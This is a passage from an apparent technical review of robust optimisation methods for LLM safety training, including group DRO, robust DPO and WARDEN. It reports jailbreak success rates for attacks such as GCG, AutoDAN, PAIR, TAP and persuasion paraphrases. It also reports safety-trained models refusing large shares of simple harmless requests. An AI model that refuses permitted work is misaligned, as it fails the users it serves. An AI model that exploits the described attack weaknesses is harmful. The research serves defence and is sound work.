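Xu and colleagues proved that the parameter error of their robust DPO shrinks at least as fast as n^(−1/4), where n is the number of training examples, compared with n^(−1/2) for ordinary DPO. At the slower rate, halving the error bound takes sixteen times as much data instead of four times as much. Sahu and Wells prove the faster rate for the KL and Wasserstein versions of REBEL. They also identify a gap in the earlier proofs, which apply bounds for a fixed model to a model that depends on the data. Their result assumes a simplified, log-linear language model and sufficiently varied data throughout the uncertainty set, so it does not directly describe fine-tuning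 a neural network.

The practical algorithms depart from the exact objectives in two ways. For the Wasserstein version, Sahu and Wells take gradients with respect to the input embeddings and penalise the squared gradient length of each example, because the square-root penalty is noisy in small batches. For the chi-square version, the paper's formula has a factor of √(2ρ) where its definition of the divergence implies √(1 + ρ). The two factors agree only when the radius ρ is 1. When ρ is below 0.5, the printed formula has no finite minimum over η, so the result of a numerical search would depend on the range it covers. The chi-square results may therefore reflect a somewhat different weighting from the one the theory describes.

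Those results were the best in the paper. The researchers trained Llama models on HelpSteer2 prompts with ArmoRM scores, then tested them on HH-RLHF, a dataset of human comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness that they had kept out of training. A "win" meant that training had increased the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. On the eight-billion-parameter model the win rates were:

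| Uncertainty set | DPO | REBEL |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 72.9% | 75.0% |
| Wasserstein | 74.2% | 76.9% |
| KL | 75.4% | 77.3% |
| Chi-square | not tested | 78.0% |

Each figure has a reported uncertainty of 1.0 to 1.6 points. The robust versions gained 1.3 to 3.0 points over the corresponding standard method, and results on the one-billion-parameter model were similar. The averages combine all the comparisons, so an improvement on helpfulness could hide a lack of progress on harmlessness. Even a win on a harmful prompt shows only that the preferred answer became relatively more likely, and the model might still comply when it writes its own answer.

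## Does it help to sort prompts into groups and train for the worst one?

The worst mixture in group DRO puts all its weight on the hardest group, but the usual training algorithm shifts weight towards hard groups gradually. This algorithm has produced large gains in image and text classification, under conditions that may not hold in safety fine-tuning. There is little evidence from safety training, and the results depend heavily on how the developer defines the groups.

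### How the group weights change during training

The algorithm of Sagawa and colleagues keeps a weight q_g for each group. At each step it computes the group's mean loss L_g on a batch of examples, multiplies the group's weight by the exponential of that loss, and rescales the weights to sum to one:

$$
q_g\;\leftarrow\;\frac{q_g\,e^{\eta L_g}}{\sum_h q_h\,e^{\eta L_h}} .
$$

The algorithm then holds the group weights q_g fixed and takes an ordinary gradient step on the weighted loss Σ q_g L_g. The number η sets how fast the group weights change. Their update is called exponentiated gradient ascent because L_g, the gradient of the weighted loss with respect to q_g, appears in an exponent, which keeps every weight positive.

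The invented example from the earlier sections shows two rounds. The three groups start with equal weights, and η is 1, far larger than a realistic value. Suppose the training step between the rounds lowers the loss from 1.20 to 0.70 on low-resource requests and from 0.40 to 0.30 on role-play jailbreaks, but raises it slightly on plain requests.

| | Plain | Role-play | Low-resource |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
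| Starting weight | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Loss in round 1 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 1.20 |
| Multiplier | 1.05 | 1.49 | 3.32 |
| Weight after round 1 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| Loss in round 2 | 0.06 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Multiplier | 1.06 | 1.35 | 2.01 |
| Weight after round 2 | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The low-resource group gains weight in the second round even though its loss has fallen a lot, because it is still the hardest group. The weights depend on each group's total loss over every round so far (here 0.11, 0.70 and 1.90), whereas the KL weights in the previous section depend only on the current loss. If the low-resource loss now drops to 0.10 and the role-play loss stays at 0.30, the gap of 1.20 between their totals shrinks by 0.20 per round, so the two groups will have equal weight after six more rounds.

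This inertia is meant to keep training stable. Sagawa and colleagues found that an earlier algorithm, which picked the group with the worst average loss at every iteration, was unstable in some settings. With inertia, however, training can keep focusing on a group for some time after another has become worse. The method's running time differs from that of ordinary training by less than 5%.

Sagawa and colleagues also prove that the algorithm converges when the loss is convex, meaning it has a single valley. The bound on the remaining error is proportional to the number of groups and shrinks with the square root of the number of steps. Going from 4 groups to 64 would multiply the steps needed for the same guarantee by at least 256. Neural networks don't have convex losses, so this is a rough reason to avoid using very many groups, not a prediction.

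### Why group DRO needs regularisation

Other researchers had already proposed group DRO for changes in labels and data sources. Sagawa and colleagues asked what it does in networks large enough to fit every training example. They used three classification tasks in which an irrelevant feature usually predicts the right answer.

In Waterbirds, the model must tell waterbirds from landbirds, and 95% of the waterbirds in the training set appear against water. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. In CelebA, the model classifies hair colour in photographs of celebrities, and only 1,387 of the 162,770 images show blond men. In MultiNLI, the model must decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Contradictions in the training data often contain words such as "never", so sentences that contain such a word but follow from the other sentence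 are rare. In each task, every combination of answer and irrelevant feature forms a group.

With standard settings, average-loss training reached at least 99.9% accuracy on the training examples of every group. On new examples, accuracy in the worst group was only 60.0% for Waterbirds, 41.1% for CelebA and 65.7% for MultiNLI. Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds to 76.9%, still about 20 points below the average. It raised MultiNLI by less than a point and left CelebA unchanged. The model fits all its training data by memorising the rare cases without learning a rule that covers them. The loss is then close to zero in every group, so changing the groups' weights has little effect.

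Regularisation, which limits how closely a model can fit its training data, changed the results. The researchers tried a strong penalty on large parameters and, separately, early stopping after a few passes through the data. With early stopping, worst-group accuracy was 86.0% under group DRO and 6.7% under average-loss training on Waterbirds, 88.3% and 25.0% on CelebA, and 77.7% and 66.0% on MultiNLI. A regularised model can't fit all its training data, and under average-loss training it fits the rare groups poorly.

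Those comparisons flatter group DRO somewhat, because regularisation also made the baseline worse. Early stopping took average-loss training on Waterbirds from 60.0% down to 6.7%. A fairer comparison lets each method use its own best settings. Sagawa and colleagues ran one, and included a simpler alternative that samples every group equally often. The worst-group accuracies, in per cent, were:

| Task | Average-loss training | Equal sampling of groups | Group DRO |
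|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Waterbirds | 63.7 | 88.0 | 91.4 |
| CelebA | 47.8 | 83.3 | 88.9 |
| MultiNLI | 66.4 | 64.8 | 77.7 |

The gains from group DRO are still large, between 11 and 41 points, though average accuracy falls by 1.4 to 3.5 points. But on the two image tasks, equal sampling achieved more than 85% of the gain without searching for the worst group. It failed on MultiNLI, where it gave too much weight to the rarest group and too little to the others.

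Equal sampling corrects for rarity, so it should help less when a group is hard for some other reason. Ramesh and colleagues tested this in a small simulation of preference learning with two groups. When the groups differed only in size, weighting examples by the inverse of group size came fairly close to the robust method. When the groups differed only in difficulty, the inverse weights were all equal, so weighting was identical to ordinary training and only the robust method lowered the worst group's loss.

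Fixed weights may also fail for a theoretical reason. Sagawa and colleagues prove that for convex losses, some set of fixed weights exists for which the DRO solution also minimises the ordinary weighted loss. For non-convex losses, they give a counterexample with two data points. One model has a worst loss of 0.6, but minimising the weighted loss leads to a different model with a worst loss of 1.0, whatever the weights. Even where suitable weights exist, finding them requires solving the DRO problem first.

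Models also overfit small groups more than large ones. In the Waterbirds model with the strong penalty, accuracy in the smallest group was 15.4 points lower on test images than on training images, compared with 1.0 point in the largest group. To compensate, the researchers added C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the number of examples in the group and C is a constant the developer tunes. A group of 100 prompts would get an extra C/10 and a group of 10,000 an extra C/100, so training would push the small group's loss lower. This adjustment raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5%, though average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

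None of these experiments involved refusals, but memorisation is probably a problem there too. Refusals are short and similar to each other, and a large language model can easily memorise a few thousand of them. If fine-tuning continues until the loss is near zero for every kind of attack, group weights have little effect. Short runs, which resemble early stopping, leave more loss for the weights to act on. The developer also needs to choose the stopping point based on performance on the worst group, which requires enough labelled prompts from each group outside the training set. Sagawa and colleagues could balance the groups in their Waterbirds validation set because they had made the images themselves, and they warn that tuning would be noisier with an unbalanced set.

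### What should the groups be in safety training?

Harm categories, such as cybercrime or harassment, are an obvious way to group prompts because many safety datasets already label them. Safety training also protects some categories better than others. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) measured how much computation an attacker needs to break a small Qwen model, before and after safety training with reinforcement learning. After training, the computation needed varied about fivefold between categories, with harassment and bullying much better protected than cybercrime and unauthorised intrusion. The likely explanation, according to the paper, is the training data, since some categories have over three times as many examples as others. If that is right, collecting or sampling more cybercrime prompts might help as much as group DRO would.

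Broad categories can also hide weaknesses. *Safety Is Not Universal* (Brito, Rios and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 language models on attacks aimed at different populations, which safety evaluations often combine under headings such as "Identity Hate". Within the same model, the rate of successful defence varied by up to 42% between populations. Group DRO can't correct this if all the populations share a group. Suppose 90% of the prompts in a hate-speech group have a loss of 0.10 and the other 10%, aimed at one minority, have a loss of 1.50. The group's mean loss is 0.24. If a fraud group has a uniform loss of 0.30, group DRO treats fraud as the worst case and moves weight away from the prompts aimed at the minority.

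Finer groups avoid this but soon become small. The XSafety dataset has 200 prompts for each combination of 14 safety issues and ten languages, so grouping by both would give 140 groups. Adding the type of attack would divide them further, and a typical batch would then contain no examples from most groups.

Groups don't need to be exact to help, at least in classification. In one CelebA test, Sagawa and colleagues replaced the gender label with whether the person was wearing lipstick and added four irrelevant attributes, such as glasses and smiling. This produced 64 groups instead of 4. Worst-group accuracy, measured on the original four groups, was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% for the exact groups and 37.8% for average-loss training. The substitute worked because lipstick is closely related to gender. A developer who doesn't know what makes certain prompts hard can't be sure of finding a substitute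 that is closely related to it.

Grouping prompts by attack family, such as role-play or encoding a request in a cipher, most closely matches what an attacker can vary, but the groups cover only the attacks on the developer's list. Attackers also combine techniques, while the standard algorithm assumes that each prompt belongs to just one group. A role-play jailbreak in Swahili, for example, belongs to both the role-play group and the Swahili group.

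#### Harmful prompts and their harmless lookalikes

Another design groups prompts as Waterbirds groups images, by crossing the property the model should detect with a feature that usually accompanies it. Here the property is harmfulness and the feature is the prompt's form, which gives four groups: harmful and harmless prompts, each in plain and jailbreak-like form. Harmless prompts in jailbreak-like form correspond to waterbirds on land. They are rare in most training sets, and a model that relies on form will refuse them. Group DRO would give them more weight whenever the model began to refuse them, but only if they have their own group.

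The same reasoning applies to languages. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (Yoon, Park and Ritter, 2026) compared safety-trained models with versions that had no safety training and found that usefulness consistently fell more in languages other than English. Several languages had both weaker protection and a larger drop in usefulness. If the Swahili group contained only harmful prompts, training could lower its loss by making the model refuse almost everything in Swahili. Separate groups for harmful and harmless prompts in each language would discourage this, because refusing harmless prompts would raise the loss for the harmless group.

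Mixing harmful and harmless groups causes its own problem, because group DRO compares raw losses. A model can learn to predict a standard refusal almost word for word, but a useful answer can take many forms, so even a very good model gives any particular wording a modest probability. Suppose the loss per word can fall to 0.1 on refusals but only to 1.0 on useful answers. The harmless groups will always look worst and get nearly all the weight, even if the model answers them well and still complies with jailbreaks. One remedy is to subtract a well-trained reference model's loss on each group from that group's loss. Another is to apply DRO only to the harmful prompts, as WARDEN does.

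A developer can also group prompts by how well the model performs on them. For example, *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) presents a reinforcement learning method that groups mathematical problems by difficulty.

### What averages hide in multilingual safety training

Languages are a good place to look for the problem that group DRO is meant to solve, because researchers usually report ASR for each one. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation*, fine-tuned several open models on safety prompts in English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali. They then tested the models in ten languages on MultiJail, a set of 315 harmful prompts that native speakers checked in each language. The ASRs for Qwen-3-8B, in per cent, include the following:

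| Language | In the training data? | Before training | Supervised fine-tuning | Self-distillation |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Arabic | Yes | 12.70 | 3.81 | 1.90 |
| Bengali | Yes | 22.22 | 8.89 | 4.76 |
| Javanese | No | 19.68 | 35.87 | 17.46 |
| Swahili | No | 94.92 | 96.19 | 63.81 |
| Average of all ten | | 21.68 | 17.08 | 9.90 |

Supervised fine-tuning lowered the average by 4.6 points, but a developer who watched only the average would have missed that Javanese got much worse and Swahili stayed near 95%.

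But the Swahili figure overstates the danger. Qin and colleagues count an attack as successful if the answer is unsafe or invalid, and invalid answers include text that is unnatural or irrelevant to the question. For one version of their own method, they break down the 63.81% ASR in Swahili into 57.14% invalid answers and only 6.67% unsafe ones. Qwen-3-8B writes poor Swahili, so many of the other failures in that language are probably invalid answers too. For the remaining languages, they report that unsafe answers account for most of the ASR. The deterioration in Javanese is therefore more worrying, though on their second test set the Javanese ASR fell slightly, from 18.0% to 16.6%.

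Qin and colleagues did not include group DRO in their main comparison, and it isn't clear that it would have helped. Javanese and Swahili were absent from the training data, so group DRO could not have upweighted them. It would probably have put the most weight on Bengali, which had the highest initial attack success rate of the four training languages. This would have helped Javanese only if better refusals in Bengali carried over to it.

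Their own method relies on transfer between languages. One copy of the model, the teacher, is given a harmful request in both English and the target language, with instructions to reason in English and answer in the target language. A second copy, the student, is given only the target-language version and is trained to match the teacher's output. On Llama-3-8B, the strongest version lowered the Swahili ASR from 69.52% to 4.13%, although Swahili was again missing from the training data. Supervised fine-tuning lowered it to 50.79% but also cut the model's score on a multilingual knowledge test from 48.17 to 17.65, so some of the apparent safety gain may have come from a general loss of ability.

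Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, included Swahili in the training data. They translated 100 pairs of safe and unsafe answers from English into six other languages, so all seven languages had the same number of examples. Supervised fine-tuning of Llama-3.1-8B on the safe answers lowered the average ASR on MultiJail from 31.91% to 22.28%, but the Swahili ASR rose slightly, from 37.78% to 39.37%, so equal amounts of data did not protect every language equally. On another benchmark, AdvBench-X, the same training lowered the Swahili ASR from 48.56% to 17.27%, so which language is worst also depends on the test.

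This looks like a better opportunity for group DRO, which could have raised Swahili's weight above one-seventh. Extra weight should help if Swahili lagged because the model needed more training on it. But Zhao and colleagues suspect the translations were at fault, since translations are often noisy in low-resource languages. If so, extra weight would make the model fit the translation errors more closely.

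Their solution was to change the training target. They measured how much higher the model's average log-probability per word is for a safe answer than for an unsafe one. Before training, this gap was 1.58 in English and 0.05 in Swahili. Their method trains the model to bring the gap in each other language close to the one in English. The MultiJail ASR fell to 10.79% in Swahili and 5.98% on average, whereas DPO on the same data left Swahili at 37.14%. The worst language improved greatly without any search over group weights, which suggests that poor supervision was at least part of the problem.

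### Group-robust DPO

Ramesh and colleagues applied the group DRO algorithm to preference training. Group-robust DPO computes the usual DPO loss for each pair of answers and multiplies the gradient by the weight of the pair's group. Unlike the original algorithm, it draws examples in proportion to group size and then divides by the group's share of the data, so small groups aren't at a disadvantage. A language with 5% of the pairs would come up in one step out of 20, but each of those steps would count 20 times as much. The researchers chose this sampling scheme because it was the most numerically stable of several they compared.

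The model also receives the group as part of the prompt. This makes sense when the groups are populations with different preferences, because the right answer may depend on who is asking. It is less useful for safety because, although a model can identify a prompt's language, a user won't disclose that a role-play request is an attack. Safety groups based on intent would have to work as in Sagawa and colleagues' experiments, where the model never receives the group label.

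The main test on real data used survey questions on politics, religion, technology and other topics, answered by people in Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. For each country, the preferred answer was the most popular option and the rejected one was another option chosen at random. The researchers fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a two-billion-parameter model, with identity preference optimization (IPO), a variant of DPO that uses a squared-error loss. They chose IPO because DPO tends to push the probability of the preferred answer towards one, which encourages overfitting.

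Over five runs, the robust version had lower loss and higher accuracy than ordinary IPO in the worst-off country, and the differences between countries shrank. The algorithm moved weight to the second and fifth groups, where the model had already done worst before preference training. If the numbering follows the order in which the paper lists the countries, these were Egypt and Japan. Japan had the most data of the five, so rarity would not explain the result, and equal sampling would have lowered Japan's weight.

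This experiment shows that group weights can make a model fit different populations more evenly, but it includes no harmful requests or refusals. Ramesh and colleagues propose separating harmful from harmless prompts as one of several groupings for future use. They note that the method offers little advantage when groups are balanced and about equally difficult. They also describe a formula that mixes the average and worst-group losses.

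### Inferring groups during reinforcement learning

Zheng, Shen and colleagues (2023) did include harmful prompts in their comparison, in *Improving Generalization of Alignment with Human Preferences through Group Invariant Learning*. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning method for RLHF, and noticed that PPO quickly improved the model on easy prompts and neglected hard ones.

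The method needs no group labels because a classifier sorts the model's answers into groups in the way that maximizes the difference in average reward between them. The language model then trains to get a high reward while keeping that difference small. A second component relaxes the usual penalty for drifting from the original model on answers that the classifier rates as hard.

For comparison, the researchers ran group DRO with the inferred groups. GPT-4 judged each method's answers against those of PPO with its standard penalty, with these results in per cent:

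| Prompts | Method | Win | Tie | Lose | Win minus lose |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Harmful | Group invariant learning | 40.4 | 33.7 | 25.9 | 14.5 |
| Harmful | Group DRO | 31.0 | 47.3 | 21.7 | 9.3 |
| Helpful | Group invariant learning | 29.5 | 63.8 | 6.8 | 22.7 |
| Helpful | Group DRO | 20.9 | 65.5 | 13.6 | 7.3 |

Group DRO beat ordinary PPO on both sets. On harmful prompts, it won less often than group invariant learning but also lost less often. The relaxed penalty may explain some of the remaining gap between the two methods. Without it, group invariant learning won 35.2% of the harmful comparisons and lost 28.5%, a margin of 6.7 points, smaller than group DRO's.

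These results only partly measure safety. The judge decided which of two answers was better overall, so a model can win with a politer refusal or a fuller explanation. Zheng, Shen and colleagues did not report an attack success rate for group DRO, and the harmful prompts were not jailbreaks adapted to the model.

Shrinking the difference between groups is also a different goal from raising the worst one. If two groups have average rewards of 0.9 and 0.5, lowering the first to 0.7 halves the difference without improving either group. This change would not improve the group DRO objective, which depends only on the lower value. The risk of penalizing differences seems real, because performance depended on keeping the penalty small. When Zheng, Shen and colleagues raised its coefficient from 0.01 to 1, their method did worse than PPO on harmful prompts, winning 27.4% of comparisons and losing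 36.9%.

### Combining group weights with changes inside groups

*TPO* (Jian and Yang, 2026) extends DPO with a worst-case search at three levels. At the top level, the group proportions can change within a total variation ball. Within each group, the prompts' embeddings can move a short distance, as in continuous adversarial training. At the lowest level, a fraction of the preference labels can be wrong.

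The third level has a simple form. Write M for the DPO margin, which measures how strongly the model favours the preferred answer compared with the reference model. The ordinary loss is log(1 + e^(−M)), and if the label is reversed it becomes log(1 + e^M). The two differ by exactly M. If up to a fraction ρ of the labels may be reversed, the worst-case loss is therefore

$$
\log\!\big(1+e^{-M}\big)+\rho\,\max(M,0).
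$$

For a positive margin, the derivative is zero when 1/(1 + e^M) = ρ, which gives M = log((1 − ρ)/ρ). With ρ = 0.05, the best margin is about 2.9. In ordinary DPO, the loss keeps falling as the margin grows. For a safety dataset, the extra term would discourage extreme confidence in refusals that annotators may have labelled wrongly.

Jian and Yang tested the method on preferences built from a dataset of emotional text. They formed six groups by clustering the embeddings of prompts and answers, then changed the groups' proportions at test time. In a harder test, they also replaced words in the prompts with synonyms and altered the preferences. The table shows the percentage of pairs in the worst group that Qwen-2.5-0.5B ranked correctly.

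| Method | Group shares change | All three changes |
|---|---:|---:|
| DPO | 76.15 | 76.40 |
| Group level only | 76.76 | 76.11 |
| Preference level only | 77.98 | 76.11 |
| Prompt level only | 80.43 | 79.65 |
| All three levels | 81.65 | 79.94 |

The group-only version amounts to group-robust DPO, and it hardly differs from plain DPO even under the shift it targets, where only the groups' shares change. Results on Llama-3.2-1B were similar, with 83.44% for DPO and 83.39% for the group-only version. On Qwen, most of the full method's 5.5-point gain seems to come from perturbing the prompts, since that alone gains 4.3 points.

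The choice of groups may explain this. Clustering puts similar texts together, but similar texts need not be equally hard for the model. Much of the variation in difficulty may therefore lie within clusters, where group weights can't correct for it. Using more groups would not necessarily help, because the error bound that Jian and Yang prove depends on the size of the smallest group, so dividing the data further weakens the guarantee.

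The experiment measures how a small model ranks emotional texts, so it is only weak evidence about refusals. Group weights would have much larger differences to act on in the multilingual models above, whose ASRs ranged from a few per cent to over 90% across languages.

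## Does putting more weight on the hardest attacks make refusals more robust?

Most of the experiments so far measured how well models rank ready-made answers. WARDEN, a method by Zhang and colleagues, was tested more directly, by attacking the trained model and counting its harmful answers. The method weights each prompt separately, so it needs no groups, and it replaces the average loss on attacked prompts with KL-DRO. Attack success fell in most comparisons, most of all where ordinary training had left many weaknesses. In three comparisons, the model also began to refuse a large share of simple harmless requests. The evaluation left out several attacks that the most basic underlying training method handles badly.

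### Training against perturbed prompts

WARDEN builds on three versions of continuous adversarial training. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) introduced two of them, CAT and CAPO, because searching for attacks in text was too slow to repeat at every training step. An earlier method, R2D2, needs about 2,570 passes through the model to find one adversarial string. CAT searches over embeddings instead and needs only 20 passes.

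For each harmful prompt x, the training data contain a refusal y⁺ (always "Sorry, I can't do that") and a harmful answer y⁻. The attack looks for a small perturbation δ that makes the harmful answer more likely. CAT then trains the model to lower

$$
\ell=\log p_\theta(y^-\mid x+\delta)-\log p_\theta(y^+\mid x+\delta),
$$

which raises the probability of the refusal and lowers that of the harmful answer. To keep the model useful, CAT adds an average loss on ordinary conversations, with seven of these for every harmful example.

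CAPO instead adapts IPO, the squared-error variant of DPO. Its loss is (h − 1/(2β))², where h is how much more the attacked model favours the refusal over the harmful answer than the original model does without an attack. With a typical β of 0.25, the target for h is 2. The comparison with the original model discourages large changes, so CAPO uses no harmless data.

This loss is symmetric around its target, so a prompt with h = −1 and one with h = 5 both have a loss of 9, although the model refuses the second more firmly than CAPO's target requires. The prompts with the highest loss are therefore not always the most vulnerable, and DRO would give extra weight to prompts the model refuses much more firmly than the target as well as to those it refuses much less firmly.

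The third version comes from *MixAT* (2025). In about half of its training batches, it rewrites the harmful requests as persuasive paraphrases and then perturbs the paraphrases' embeddings. The other batches work as in CAT.

In all three methods, the attack used in training matters more than the rest of the fine-tuning. When Xhonneux and colleagues trained a small Gemma model with CAPO's loss and perturbations, the success rate of one automated attack fell from 70% to 17.5%, but it fell by only 2.5 points when they left out the perturbations.

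### How WARDEN sets the weights

WARDEN takes the losses on the harmful prompts in a batch and combines them using the KL formula derived earlier, with one added constant:

$$
\lambda\rho+(\lambda+\kappa)\,\log\Big(\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} e^{\ell_i/(\lambda+\kappa)}\Big).
$$

Here B is the number of harmful prompts, ρ is the radius, and λ is the dual variable for the radius constraint. The temperature is λ + κ, where the positive constant κ prevents division by zero when λ = 0.

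The search for the worst case thus covers only one batch at a time. A CAPO batch has 64 harmful prompts. At a radius of 0.1, the most common setting in the experiments, the hardest prompt can receive at most about 10% of the weight, compared with 1.6% under equal weights. A CAT batch has only about eight harmful prompts, so the hardest can receive at most about 29%, compared with 12.5%. These shifts are moderate. In the invented example from the earlier sections, the same radius would raise the share of low-resource requests from 5% to about 16%.

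Zhang and colleagues set λ in two main ways. Differentiating the formula shows how they differ:

$$
\frac{\partial}{\partial\lambda}=\rho-\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\text{equal weights}),
$$

where q is the current set of weights. The *optimised* version solves for λ at every training step, which means finding the value at which the divergence equals the radius. If the weights stay inside the radius even at λ = 0, it uses zero, and the temperature is then κ (0.07 to 0.1 in these runs).

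The *learned* version starts the temperature λ at 5 and adjusts it in small gradient steps. The derivative with respect to λ never exceeds the radius ρ, so each step can lower λ by at most the learning rate times ρ. With the published settings, the total drop over a full run is less than 0.2. If the code follows the published rule, λ stays above 4.8, and a prompt whose loss is one unit higher than another's gets only about 1.2 times the weight. Unless losses in a batch differ by several units, this is close to ordinary averaging.

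### What happened to attacks and harmless requests

The researchers tested four models with seven or eight billion parameters, using 40 prompts from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. They sent the requests plainly, inside human-written jailbreaks, and with two automated attacks: GCG, which appends a string of tokens optimised against the model, and AutoDAN, which evolves whole jailbreak prompts with a genetic algorithm. Each prompt accounts for 2.5 percentage points of the attack success rate (ASR) on every attack except the human-written jailbreaks.

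They measured overrefusal with 40 harmless queries from Xhonneux and colleagues, such as "Tell me a story" and "Explain how to bake a chocolate cake". Compliance is the share of these queries that the model answers. The table gives ASR averaged over the four attacks, then compliance, both in per cent.

| Model | Base method | Average loss | WARDEN, learned λ | WARDEN, optimised λ |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
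| Zephyr-7B | CAT | 7.5 / 90 | 3.88 / 100 | 6.25 / 97.5 |
| Zephyr-7B | CAPO | 22.62 / 97.5 | 19.75 / 55 | 12.13 / 47.5 |
| Zephyr-7B | MixAT | 1.25 / 97.5 | 0 / 100 | not tested |
| Mistral-7B | CAT | 10 / 100 | 5.62 / 95 | 5.75 / 95 |
| Mistral-7B | CAPO | 44.12 / 97.5 | 38.63 / 95 | 20.63 / 95 |
| Llama-2-7B | CAT | 10.63 / 97.5 | 7.75 / 97.5 | 6.5 / 97.5 |
| Llama-2-7B | CAPO | 0 / 85 | 0.25 / 97.5 | 0.125 / 97.5 |
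| Llama-3-8B | CAT | 6.25 / 100 | 0 / 65 | 4.5 / 100 |
| Llama-3-8B | MixAT | 3.125 / 90 | 1.25 / 100 | not tested |

The attack success rate (ASR) fell in 14 of the 16 comparisons and was already zero in the other two. The clearest improvement was for CAPO on Mistral with an optimised λ. Successful plain requests fell from 27 to 13 out of 40, and successful GCG attacks fell from 22 to 11, while compliance dropped by only one query.

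Other improvements rest on very few prompts. With MixAT on Llama-3, GCG was the only attack that ever succeeded, and its successes fell from five to two. Both MixAT baselines are released checkpoints, whereas Zhang and colleagues trained the WARDEN versions themselves, so training differences may explain part of the change.

#### Was CAPO a fair baseline?

The largest gains came on weak baselines. Mistral trained with CAPO but without DRO still answered 67.5% of plain harmful requests, compared with 80% for the undefended model. Xhonneux and colleagues list full CAPO settings only for two smaller models, Gemma and Phi-3, so the Mistral and Zephyr baselines may have been poorly tuned. Zhang and colleagues, however, chose WARDEN's radius and other new settings separately for each model.

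DRO made CAPO more robust on Mistral and Zephyr, but switching to CAT would have helped more. On Mistral, CAPO with an optimised λ had about twice the ASR of plain CAT (20.63% against 10%). On Zephyr, the best CAPO version had a higher ASR than plain CAT (12.13% against 7.5%) and much lower compliance (47.5% against 90%).

#### Did the models stay useful?

With WARDEN, scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning stayed within four points of the baseline, which supports the abstract's claim that it reduces attack success "while maintaining model utility". But the claim doesn't hold for all the harmless queries. The paper presents Llama-3's fall from 100% to 65% as the main exception, but Zephyr's fall was larger. With CAPO and an optimised λ, Zephyr failed 21 of the 40 simple queries, up from one.

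CAPO's lack of harmless training data may have contributed, but that can't be the whole explanation. The same change barely affected Mistral and raised Llama-2's compliance from 85% to 97.5%. The Llama-3 model that became less compliant was trained with CAT, which does use harmless data.

The 40 queries are also an easy test. *MixAT* reports that a released CAT version of Zephyr answered 97.5% of them but only 50.8% of XSTest, where the undefended model answered 98.8%. Zhang and colleagues did not report XSTest results, so a WARDEN model with perfect compliance in the table could still refuse many borderline requests.

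#### How much could be chance?

WARDEN's results have no error bars, and results for the same method vary widely. On Llama-3-8B, the plain CAT model that Zhang and colleagues retrained had 100% compliance and a GCG success rate of 22.5%. A released CAT checkpoint had 85% and 2.5% in the same table, and another retrained version had 65% and 7.5% in *MixAT*. None of these three models used DRO, but their compliance varies as much as the drop from 100% with the retrained CAT to 65% with WARDEN and a learned λ. That drop may therefore be due more to the training run than to DRO's weighting of attacks, especially since a learned λ should change the weights only slightly.

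The attacks themselves seem to add less noise. *MixAT* reports that over three rounds of attacks on one CAT model, GCG's success rate stayed between 5% and 7.5% and AutoDAN's did not change. Compliance on XSTest varied more, from 62.8% to 88.4% across three training runs of MixAT on Zephyr with different random seeds.

### Does sharper weighting help?

Zhang and colleagues tested WARDEN's settings on Mistral with CAPO. With an optimised λ, the average attack success rate was lowest at a radius near 0.1 and rose at larger radii, while utility stayed fairly stable. They suggest that larger radii overemphasise a few high-loss prompts.

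The treatment of λ made a bigger difference:

| Objective | Average ASR |
|---|---:|
| KL-DRO, λ fixed at 5 | 53.6% |
| CAPO with average loss | 44.1% |
| KL-DRO, λ learned from 5 | 36.9% |
| KL-DRO, λ optimised at each step | 20.6% |

The fixed version did worse than CAPO without DRO, so adding exponential weights doesn't guarantee an improvement. The optimised version may do better because it lowers the temperature as the losses become more equal, which keeps the weights from evening out. Zhang and colleagues found that the optimised λ moved quickly towards small values during training.

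The gap between the fixed and learned versions is harder to explain. Both start with λ at 5. With the settings for this model, the published rule lets λ fall by at most 0.04 or rise by at most about 1.5 over CAPO's 360 steps. The two versions should therefore have trained on similar objectives, yet their ASRs differ by almost 17 points. Either the code doesn't follow the published rule for updating λ, or results vary a lot between runs. If results vary that much, the 24-point advantage of the optimised version over ordinary CAPO is less certain. Repeating each version with several random seeds would settle whether they do.

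### Attacks outside the training data

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that reweighting the attacks in training does not guarantee robustness to substantially different ones. *MixAT* shows how large the remaining weakness can be. It tests three further attacks, all of which use language to disguise the request. PAP applies set persuasion techniques, while PAIR and TAP use another language model to rewrite the prompt repeatedly. The ASRs on Llama-3-8B, in per cent, were:

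| Attack | Undefended | CAT | MixAT |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Plain requests | 25.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | 82.5 | 5.0 | 0.0 |
| AutoDAN | 22.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GCG | 47.5 | 7.5 | 22.5 |
| PAP | 45.0 | 30.0 | 0.0 |
| TAP | 47.5 | 47.5 | 2.5 |
| PAIR | 67.5 | 70.0 | 2.5 |
| At least one attack succeeds | 90.0 | 82.5 | 25.0 |

The first four rows are the attacks in WARDEN's evaluation, and CAT already handles them well, but CAT offers no protection against TAP or PAIR. CAT's average attack success rate over the first four rows is 3.1%, yet for 82.5% of the prompts, at least one attack worked. WARDEN might also help against rewritten requests, but its published results don't show whether it does.

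Adding paraphrases to the training data closed most of the gap, even for PAIR and TAP, which MixAT does not use in training. A version of Zephyr trained on paraphrases without embedding perturbations resisted PAP almost completely, but 55% of GCG attacks still succeeded. Generating the training attacks in advance against the original Llama-3 model, instead of against the model as it changed during training, raised the share of prompts on which at least one attack succeeded from 25% to 52.5%. This supports one part of the DRO idea, continually searching for the current model's weaknesses, but it concerns how attacks are generated, not how they are weighted.

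#### Sampling new prompts from a diffusion model

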